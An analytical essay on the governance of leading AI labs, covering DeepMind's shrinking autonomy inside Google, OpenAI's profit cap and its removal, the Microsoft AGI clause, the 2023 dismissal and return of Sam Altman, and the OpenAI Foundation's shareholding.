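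But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could reassign that authority. In June 2025 he gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, a second post as Google's chief AI architect. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. He reported to Pichai in the new post and still to Hassabis in the old one. On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind as a senior vice president reporting only to Pichai, and nobody took the title of chief executive.

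*Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reports that, according to a Google spokesperson, Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on DeepMind's major decisions. It also reports that several non-technical teams were to move from DeepMind to corporate Google, and calls the changes a further erosion of DeepMind's autonomy. Three DeepMind engineers gave a similar account to Nolan (2026) in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Google denied that power was shifting to California. It said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

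Hassabis may well have wanted to go. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking, who said that nobody had forced him out and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. The Information argued that the announcement meant little because Kavukcuoglu already ran the laboratory day to day. If so, Hassabis had lost or given up much of his influence before August, without any formal decision that an outsider could have noticed or opposed.

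Pichai chose Hassabis's successor, and that matters more for the mission than whether Hassabis stepped down voluntarily or was forced out. Trust between two people doesn't pass to a successor as a board seat would. Kavukcuoglu may care about safety as much as Hassabis does, and he told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed. But he took over when Google's models were behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Pichai called for acceleration in his message to staff.

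Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, has no executive title either, but Cai reports that he has recently steered resources towards recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself without human help). Unlike Hassabis, he can back his advice with a large block of Alphabet's votes.

Google also showed in August that it can accept an economic interest without control. Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, PBC. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reports that Google will invest in the company and supply its cloud computing. Dean said the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Google evidently doesn't object to this in principle, but it can do without control of a small start-up much more easily than control of the laboratory that builds its main AI models.

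### The dispute over military use

The limits on military use that the founders sought in 2014 have also failed. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis signed a separate pledge that year to take no part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. Google dropped its own pledge in February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. Nolan reports that in April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

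More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June. By his account, he had collected over 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Dean, proposed a body to review such uses, and finally written to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Nothing came of the proposal before Google signed. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that multiple employees have publicly said they resigned over the deal.

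Hassabis maintains that DeepMind's principles have not changed. He may have argued against the contract in private and lost, in which case he had too little influence to protect a condition he had cared about since the sale. Or he may have come to think military work is acceptable, as many thoughtful people do, in which case the condition lasted only until he changed his mind. An independent board might also have approved the contract, since refusal could harm a company, as it did when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for not dropping its own restrictions. But with such a board, Google would have had to persuade people it did not employ.

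Some of the London staff have since sought formal power of their own, launching a bid for union recognition in May 2026, the first at a leading AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service, where the two sides have already disagreed about which employees the union would cover. Even if the union wins recognition through the statutory procedure, British law would by default require Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays.

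## What did OpenAI's profit cap do, and why was it dropped?

DeepMind's founders sold their company before they tried to put it under independent control. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI from the start, and its difficulty was raising money without losing that control. Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million in all, and by 2018 its leaders expected to need billions for computing power and staff. Altman later recalled someone saying that too little would happen at a nonprofit and too much at a for-profit, so they looked for something in between.

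### A partnership with a ceiling on returns

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a partnership that took over most of the staff and could accept outside investors. The nonprofit's board controlled it. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed limit, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors the limit was 100 times the money they put in. (The Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies pledge part of any extreme profits in advance, rests on a similar idea.)

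If an investor puts in I, and would have received R without a cap, then

investor's payout = the smaller of R and 100I,

nonprofit's payout = whatever remains of R.

An investor who puts in $10 million can receive at most $1 billion. If the uncapped return would be $3 billion, the investor receives $1 billion and the nonprofit receives the other $2 billion. If it would be $900 million, the investor keeps all of it, because the cap only affects returns above a hundred times the investment.

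This example covers only one investor, but the nonprofit was entitled to the excess only after payouts had reached everyone's caps. A January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying the charity he had helped to fund, gives the total of those caps as "north of $250 billion". According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the nonprofit also received a capped stake of its own in 2019, in exchange for the assets it transferred to the partnership.

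Investors signed agreements stating that OpenAI's charter came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions, including payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The rule addressed a real risk, since three of the eight directors in 2019 were employees, and one of them, co-founder Greg Brockman, had written in a private note in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

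### Lower caps, and then a rising one

OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples, and for several years it did. It negotiated each cap separately. Microsoft, which Fortune (2019) reported was not part of the first round, had these terms by the court's account:

| Investment | Most the investor could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| First-round investors, 2019 | Depended on the sum invested | 100 |
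| Microsoft, 2019: $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| Microsoft, 2021: $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| Microsoft, 2023: $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites a 2021 remark by Altman that the cap was in "single digits now", which fits Microsoft's second investment. The later, lower multiples were not necessarily stricter, because a company that has already grown a great deal has less room to grow again. Six times may be as hard for a late investor to reach as 100 times was for an early one.

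The 2023 agreement loosened the cap by raising it 20 percent a year, so the cap restricted the speed of Microsoft's profits more than their total. Four rises would lift Microsoft's $60 billion limit to $124 billion, and ten would lift it to $372 billion. If Microsoft's claim on the profits started below the limit and grew by less than 20 percent a year, it would never reach the limit, and the nonprofit would never receive any excess from that investment.

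In 2023, news reports disclosed the rise, but the forum post found no acknowledgement of it from OpenAI. That May, Altman told Congress that "binding legal commitments" capped the profits of investors and employees. That was true, but the largest known cap was already due to start rising.

### Who wants to gamble?

A cap also changes which risks people want a company to take. Suppose an investor has a $1 billion cap, and the company can choose between a safe course that returns $0.8 billion for certain and a gamble with an even chance of $4 billion or nothing. These are the average payouts:

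| | Safe course | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Investor without a cap | $0.8 billion | $2 billion |
| Investor with a $1 billion cap | $0.8 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Nonprofit entitled to the excess | Nothing | $1.5 billion |

The uncapped investor prefers the gamble, while the capped investor prefers the safe course because they would receive only $1 billion of the $4 billion if the gamble succeeded. If the gamble is releasing a powerful model that nobody has tested properly, the cap removes the investor's reason to push for it. However, the cap has this effect only when an investor's returns are close to it. An investor who has made three times their money so far, with a limit of 100 times, wants much the same risks as an ordinary shareholder.

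The nonprofit would get nothing from the safe course and $3 billion if the gamble succeeded. If it cares about money, it therefore has the strongest reason to gamble, and it is also the party in control. It would even favour a bad bet. With an even chance of $1.2 billion or nothing, the company would make $0.6 billion on average, which is less than the safe course, but the nonprofit would expect $100 million from the bet and nothing from the safe course. Holding a capped stake itself would not necessarily remove this incentive. If the nonprofit also held a tenth of the capped interests, it would expect $150 million from the bad bet and $80 million from the safe course.

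None of these figures includes harm to outsiders. Suppose failure of the original gamble would also cost the public $3 billion. The gamble's average gain, counting everyone, would then be $0.5 billion, and the safe course would be better. Directors who put the mission first would choose the safe course, but those who had come to think of the nonprofit's future income as the mission would choose the gamble.

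The cap weakened the profit motive of investors, who did not control OpenAI. But it gave the nonprofit that did control OpenAI a financial interest in extreme success, because returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The rule barring directors with financial stakes from voting on conflicts of interest did not address this, since the directors themselves would not receive the money. Keeping OpenAI to its mission therefore depended on directors caring more about safe AI than about the nonprofit's wealth.

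### The power to declare AGI

OpenAI limited both Microsoft's profits and its access to OpenAI's technology. From 2019 Microsoft was the preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI" technologies. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the nonprofit's board could declare that OpenAI had built it. Microsoft would have no rights to AGI or to later technology. After such a declaration, the board could have withheld the technology, subsidised access to it or, as Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) suggests, transferred control to a government body.

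Declaring AGI would also have been worth a lot of money to OpenAI. It could have sold its best systems without Microsoft as a competitor and, under the terms the companies published in 2025, stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. Microsoft therefore gained from every year of delay. If the payments came to $5 billion a year, for example, declaring AGI two years early would save OpenAI $10 billion.

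This gave the nonprofit's board a financial reason to use its power, which guardians of a mission usually lack. But it was a reason to declare AGI early, whatever the state of the technology, and an outsider would have struggled to tell whether a declaration was made for safety or to escape a contract. OpenAI could also gain from the clause without invoking it, by offering to give it up in return for better terms. However, OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers, so a disputed declaration might have done it more harm than good.

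The companies seem to have narrowed the board's discretion in 2023. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that their agreement from that year counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. (That is much less than the court's $250 billion, perhaps because employees and the nonprofit itself also held capped interests.) Under this definition, Microsoft would lose access to the technology only once it could generate enough profit to pay Microsoft everything it was due. A system could outperform people at most kinds of work and still not count as AGI if competition kept its price low. Because the test was the ability to generate profits, someone would have had to forecast them, which left plenty of room for dispute.

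In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). That made a self-serving declaration harder, but it also took the final decision away from the nonprofit's board. The same agreement reduced the effect of a declaration. If the panel confirmed AGI, the revenue share would end, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would lapse in 2030 anyway. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, so the clause could no longer serve its purpose of keeping AGI out of a commercial partner's hands.

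Most of the AGI clause's remaining effects ended in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. Two months earlier, the companies had said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. A finding by the panel might still affect Microsoft's access to research methods, if that term survives, but it would affect little else.

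The new agreement also caps OpenAI's total payments to Microsoft. The Information put the cap at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. Unlike the cap OpenAI adopted in 2019, this one benefits all of OpenAI's shareholders, because money that isn't paid to Microsoft stays in the company.

### The case for ordinary shares

OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits mainly because it needed more money than people would invest under them. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, published in December 2024, OpenAI wrote that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In a letter to California's attorney general the following May, it added that many potential investors had turned it down because of its structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it.

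OpenAI had reason to stress the pressure it was under because it was trying to persuade a regulator, but other reports support its account. Reuters reported in *OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* (2024) that the valuation in that year's funding round depended on removing the cap. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) cites a New York Times report that the investment would turn into debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years.

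The earlier gamble shows why investors objected to the cap. An even chance of $4 billion is worth $2 billion on average to an investor without a cap but $0.5 billion to one capped at $1 billion, who should therefore pay at most a quarter as much for it. The discount is largest for companies whose value lies in a small chance of enormous success, and OpenAI was competing with companies that had no cap. OpenAI noted in its letter that Google was committed to spending $75 billion on AI that year and that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion.

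Altman gave a further reason in a letter to staff, published by OpenAI (2025). He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". In 2020 he had worried that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything of value that anyone could ever reach, and had said that no single group of investors should have that. Having several strong competitors makes that outcome less likely.

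That argument is weaker than it seems, because if competition will hold profits down, investors will rarely reach their caps, and removing the caps is worth little to anyone. Investors who insisted on removing them presumably thought they had a fair chance of reaching them.

They may also have disliked the complexity. According to Fortune (2025), Altman said that converting to a public benefit corporation would give OpenAI "a more understandable structure", and that more capital would make mergers easier. Each investor had a separate multiple, and one of them rose every year, which must have made the caps hard to value. But OpenAI could have simplified the caps without giving up the nonprofit's whole claim on very large profits. The nonprofit did keep a small part of that claim, because it will receive extra shares if the company reaches a certain valuation.

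### What did the public lose?

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to profits above the caps and took ordinary shares, about 26 percent of the company. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) valued the shares at about $130 billion. He stressed that the foundation would have large resources "before AGI arrives", whereas under the caps it might have waited many years for any excess profits.

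Critics thought the charity had given up far too much. Not for Private Gain, a group of legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, had warned in April that removing the caps might be "a massive reallocation of wealth from humanity at large" to shareholders. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, put the transfer in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, replied that the company now had the same structure as Patagonia and Anthropic. That fairly describes the legal form, but the critics objected to what the charity had given up to adopt it.

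Rough arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. Let P be everything the company ever pays to its owners, and suppose the caps add up to $250 billion. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would receive any part of P above $250 billion. With 26 percent of the shares, it receives 0.26P. The old terms give it more only if P exceeds about $338 billion.

| Total paid to owners | Nonprofit under the caps | Nonprofit with 26% of shares |
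|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |

With shares instead of the profit caps, the foundation is better off if OpenAI does moderately well and much worse off if it does spectacularly well. This comparison leaves out the nonprofit's own capped stake, the extra shares and any dilution by later investors. It also assumes the caps' total stayed at its 2019 level, although new investors and the yearly rise in Microsoft's cap would have increased it. If the caps had totaled $1 trillion, the foundation would do better with shares until payouts passed about $1.35 trillion.

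*The Mask Comes Off*, an earlier post by Mowshowitz, argues that most of OpenAI's value lies in the extreme upside, which would make the exchange a poor one for the foundation. OpenAI would reply that without new investors there might have been no extreme upside to share. On the figures above, the foundation's $260 billion from a $1 trillion company equals what it would have received under the caps from a company that paid out $510 billion. If removing the caps roughly doubled OpenAI's eventual profits, the foundation lost nothing. Nobody can check whether it did, because that depends on what investors would have done if OpenAI had refused them.

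On paper, the exchange also removed the nonprofit's reason to prefer a gamble that loses money on average. With 26 percent of the shares, the foundation would expect $208 million from the safe course and $156 million from the bad bet described earlier. It still prefers the $4 billion gamble, as any shareholder would.

People have also doubted that the caps would ever have applied. Feldman and colleagues quote a comment in the Observer that the cap was "so high that it might as well not exist". When Musk was asked in court whether a cap on investors' profits kept OpenAI true to its nonprofit promises, he answered that it depended on how high the cap was, and that with a very high one OpenAI was really a for-profit (Fortune, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, 2026).

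In 2019, when OpenAI had about 100 employees and no commercial product, $250 billion was a remote prospect, but it later looked less remote. GeekWire reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment. That is exactly the sum of Microsoft's three caps, so the projection was apparently based on Microsoft reaching all of them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. By May 2026, according to CBS News, OpenAI was worth $852 billion. Ignoring dilution, a stake bought when OpenAI was worth less than about $8.5 billion would by then have been worth more than 100 times its purchase price.

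That valuation is weaker evidence than it appears, because buyers were paying for shares without a cap, and a high share price doesn't mean investors have been paid. According to Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI can not have money both ways* (2025), SoftBank, a Japanese group investing $30 billion, was unlikely ever to make 100 times its money ($3 trillion), and early backers such as Khosla Ventures would probably gain more from the change. But 100 times is the wrong test for late investors if their caps resembled Microsoft's, because a cap of six times would have limited SoftBank to $180 billion.

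Investors made removing the caps a condition of funding, which is the best evidence that the caps might have mattered. A promise to give away everything above $250 billion cost investors very little in 2019, when hardly anyone expected such profits, but it became expensive as the profits became believable. In the handover model, an owner breaks such a promise by refusing to give something up. Here the nonprofit held both the claim to the excess profits and control of the company, and its own board agreed to the exchange because the company needed money from people who would not accept the caps. OpenAI had left itself room for this in 2019, when it wrote that it might update the structure "as the world changes". The public was supposed to receive the excess but had no vote on the exchange. In May 2026, a jury rejected the claims in Musk's lawsuit as too late.

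## Why did OpenAI's board lose after dismissing its chief executive in 2023?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their strongest power over the company and dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the night of 21 November they had agreed to take him back, although no court had overruled them and no shareholder had outvoted them. They had the legal power to dismiss him but lacked usable power, the ability to make a decision last once the people it affects have responded.

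### Five days in November

The board had six members, including Altman and its chair, Greg Brockman. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They removed both Altman and Brockman from the board. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and the board expected "a seamless transition".

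The directors also expected Brockman to stay in his job. He resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reports that three others also left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues report that at a hastily called staff meeting, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the dismissal was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover".

By Saturday the dismissal had endangered a sale of employees' shares. Clark, Holmes and Victor, in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, reported that the investment firm Thrive Capital had been leading the purchase, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion and might have closed within weeks. Three former employees who had planned to sell now expected a lower price or no sale, according to an extract in The Loadstar.

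The directors spent part of that weekend discussing a merger with Anthropic. Drew notes that a merger could have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, he recalled that the talks were extremely brief and that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles.

Murati was trying to bring Altman back, so on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone.

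More than 700 of about 770 people signed, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The lower count of nearly 670 probably dates from when people were still signing. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, three days after telling Altman he was fired, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the magazine 中国企业家杂志 that draws on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*.

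On Tuesday night the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. The directors did not lose everything, because D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman stayed off the board until March 2024, and an outside law firm was to investigate what had happened. The share sale soon resumed at the same valuation. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more.

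### Did the staff revolt for money?

The sale gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back. If current staff had sold the whole $1 billion, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each, although former employees and other investors could sell too.

But carrying out the threat to leave would have cost employees much of that money, because OpenAI's shares would have been worth little without its staff. An employee who cared only about money would have wanted the threat to succeed without having to leave. The first few people to sign may have risked their jobs, but signing became safer as the list grew, because the board could hardly dismiss everyone. Anyone who refused might have been left at a company with almost no staff. Some of the 700 who signed may therefore not have firmly decided to leave, but the directors could not find out how many were bluffing without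 risking the company.

The first resignations are harder to explain by money. Brockman and Pachocki left on Friday, before reports that the sale was in doubt, and mass departures could only lower the value of any stock they held.

Sutskever voted for the dismissal even though he held a stake in OpenAI. The board had announced that its independent directors held no equity, which was true of the three outsiders but did not cover him. By May 2026 he estimated his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He testified that he had not worried about losing it on the weekend of the dismissal. We have only his word for that, but someone whose main concern was his stock would probably not have started the dispute.

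Many employees trusted Altman, or at least trusted him more than they trusted the directors. They worked with him, whereas Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. But people could support Altman's return without trusting him. In testimony reported by Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She still campaigned for his return, and told a conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted.

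### Evidence that the staff never saw

The directors had much more evidence than they made public. At their request, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Newsday reports that Toner told the court the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. A pattern is harder to explain in a short announcement than one serious offence. Publishing the memo might also have exposed Murati as a source when the directors needed her to run the company.

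At the trial in 2026, Murati testified that Altman had once falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the directors. The jury never decided whose account was right, because Musk had sued too late.

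The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

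Outsiders cannot check these findings, because OpenAI did not publish the full report. The new directors who received it also got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back. Even so, the summary partly supports the old board. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had stated its reasons accurately, and OODAloop (2024) quotes the new chair, Bret Taylor, as saying that it had "acted in good faith".

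Trust and safety are harder to separate than WilmerHale's distinction suggests. If Murati's account is correct, Altman misled a senior colleague about whether a model needed a safety review. Directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them about such reviews, even if no particular product worries them. Dismissing him for a lack of candour could therefore have served the mission. The directors could have argued this, but they gave the staff no example that would have let the staff judge the argument.

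### A successor who wanted Altman back

The board announced its "utmost confidence" in Murati on Friday and replaced her on Sunday. The directors seem to have assumed that she would support Altman's removal because she had complained about him. According to Fortune (2026), when Altman texted her that weekend to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered, "Sam this is very bad". Toner later testified that Murati had been waiting to see which side would win without realising that her own choice would decide it. Toner had reason to blame someone else for the defeat, but the sequence of events fits her account. If Murati had defended the dismissal and told the staff what she had told Sutskever, some of them would probably have hesitated.

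Sutskever misjudged the staff as well. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with him. Yet he testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. It had not occurred to him to check Murati's claims with the other people his memo named. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, completing an inquiry or letting Altman respond.

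The directors who favoured removal had a reason for secrecy. Sutskever sent his memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions he would "find a way to make them disappear". Four of the six directors favoured removal, so Altman needed to win back only one to tie the vote. Each executive or investor they consulted would have made a leak more likely, so they could not both prepare thoroughly and keep the secret. Still, Sutskever had been thinking about the problem for a year, and the board could have used a small part of that time to find a chief executive who agreed with its decision.

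### Powerless or unprepared?

The board may have lost because a board bound to a mission can never win against staff who own stock and a partner with the money to hire them, or just because these directors prepared badly.

A simple calculation shows how much preparation could have changed. Suppose the directors rated each outcome by how well it served the mission. An intact company under a new chief executive scores 100, Altman's return scores 60, and a company whose staff have left for Microsoft scores 20. If p is the probability that the staff really leave, the directors should hold out when

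100(1 − p) + 20p > 60,

which means when p is below 50 percent. After more than 700 people had signed the letter, few directors would have thought the risk that low. A respected successor and a convincing explanation might have brought it down.

The result also depends on how bad the directors think the chief executive's return would be. If Altman's return scored only 30, they should hold out unless the chance of a walkout were above 87.5 percent. A board convinced that its chief executive was about to release a dangerous model might therefore accept a risk that would be reckless in a dispute over candour. If WilmerHale was right about the directors' motives, their retreat is weak evidence of what a board would do in such an emergency.

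Once Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff, the company's collapse would not have ended its work. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied, by Sutskever's account, that this could be consistent with the mission. Her reply shocked people, but a nonprofit formed to keep AI safe might reasonably prefer no company to a dangerous one. However, the researchers could have continued at Microsoft, which already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology and answered to no nonprofit. Better preparation by the board could not have removed that option, since Microsoft would have wanted the researchers anyway.

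Even boards with no mission to guard can find it hard to do without a founder. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that the board ruled out his return, then voted unanimously to reinstate him about six days later. Nvidia's shares rose more than 31 percent before the market opened, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia’s Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move*.

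The comparison is loose, because Huang had resigned and Nvidia's directors may simply have changed their minds on the evidence. They said talks with him and advice from the US government had satisfied them. But the jump in the share price shows how much investors thought the company depended on one man. OpenAI's directors faced the same kind of dependence, mostly among staff, and it would have weakened them with or without a mission.

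Employees' stakes have grown since 2023. Parameter reports that more than 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, an average of about $11 million each, and that about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million. Those who still hold a lot of stock have more to lose from a board that slows the company down. But someone who has already received $11 million can better afford to stay through a crisis, or to leave on principle, so the pressure on a future board may not have grown as much as employees' stakes.

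The evidence suggests that the board lost more because it prepared badly than because it lacked power. Murati's conduct mattered a great deal, and the directors could have learned where she stood before they voted. But even a well-prepared board might have lost, because the staff would still have had stock and Microsoft would still have had jobs for them.

The episode is also weaker evidence about board powers that depend less on staff cooperation. A dismissal lasts only if staff accept a new chief executive, whereas blocking a release requires only that they not release the model. Even so, a chief executive who is confident of surviving dismissal has less reason to obey an order to withhold a model.

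### How a board could win

A board in the same position would need an explanation it could publish at once, backed by evidence that did not depend on one executive's account. It could ask outside lawyers to check the main allegations before the vote. If the inquiry could not stay secret, the board could suspend the chief executive until the inquiry ended, which staff might accept more easily than a sudden dismissal.

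The board would also have needed a successor who had seen the evidence, agreed with the decision and was willing to defend it to angry colleagues. It would have needed a few senior researchers willing to stay, since others would look to them when deciding whether to leave. It would also have needed to know how Microsoft, the company's main supplier of computing power, was likely to react. Telling Microsoft a day earlier might have prevented its offer to the staff, or might have given Altman a day to organise.

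If the board had waited a few weeks for the share sale to close, employees would have had one less reason to revolt. But Thrive and the other investors would have bought shares at an $86 billion valuation without knowing that the directors were about to dismiss the chief executive, and they might well have sued. The board could instead have postponed the sale and promised employees a later one, though it could not have guaranteed the price.

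Even with all this in place, some people would probably leave. The directors would have to decide in advance how many departures they could accept and which outcomes would harm the mission more than reinstating the chief executive.

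## Does a large shareholding keep the OpenAI Foundation to its mission?

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 ran a nonprofit whose claim on OpenAI's profits might never have paid anything. That nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company but also owns more than a fifth of its stock. Because the foundation has a large investment to protect, it might oversee the company more closely than the old board did. The investment might also make it reluctant to slow the company down.

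### The plan that OpenAI dropped

OpenAI's leaders first wanted to end the nonprofit's control. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, news of the plan broke in September 2024, and OpenAI soon defended it by arguing that a successful company would leave the nonprofit well funded. The nonprofit would have kept economic rights but no control rights, and would mainly have handed out grants.

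Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, began a review that October, hired her own financial adviser and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from both attorneys general. By September 2025, the nonprofit's chair had promised in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit would keep its authority and also receive stock worth more than $100 billion.

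The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the foundation's stake at 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft's at roughly 27 percent. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

The foundation controls the company through separate Class N stock, not through its ordinary shares. Under the agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), Class N stock carries the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. (Anthropic also has Class N stock, but it has no votes.) The foundation could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. The agreement uses the word "sole" only for appointments, so other stockholders may also be able to remove directors, but the foundation would choose the replacements.

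The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The higher the price at that point, the more shares the foundation receives. The price would have to grow by about 16.6 percent a year to reach the threshold. The company would then be worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Transformer noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the warrant provides.

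The warrant brings back a little of the old profit cap's incentive to gamble. Suppose a safe strategy would make the company worth $4 trillion in 2040, while a risky one would give it an even chance of being worth $8 trillion or nothing. The foundation's ordinary shares have the same average value under both strategies, but the warrant pays out only if the gamble succeeds. However, because the warrant depends on the share price in 2040, it gives the foundation little reason to rush out a model to raise the price next month.

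### The stake in late 2026

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026), an update from the group that campaigned against the restructuring, estimates that the foundation's stake fell to 22.3 percent, worth about $190 billion, if all the money bought new shares.

OpenAI has also prepared to sell shares to the public. It made its first filing in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. By September it was seeking private money instead. Investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). In November it reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

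That round was still open on 1 December. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI now wanted at most $20 billion, down from $30 billion, because investors were less interested than it expected. If OpenAI raises the full $20 billion by selling new shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the foundation will own about 22 percent of the company, worth about $275 billion. The share price would then have roughly doubled since October 2025, far short of a tenfold rise.

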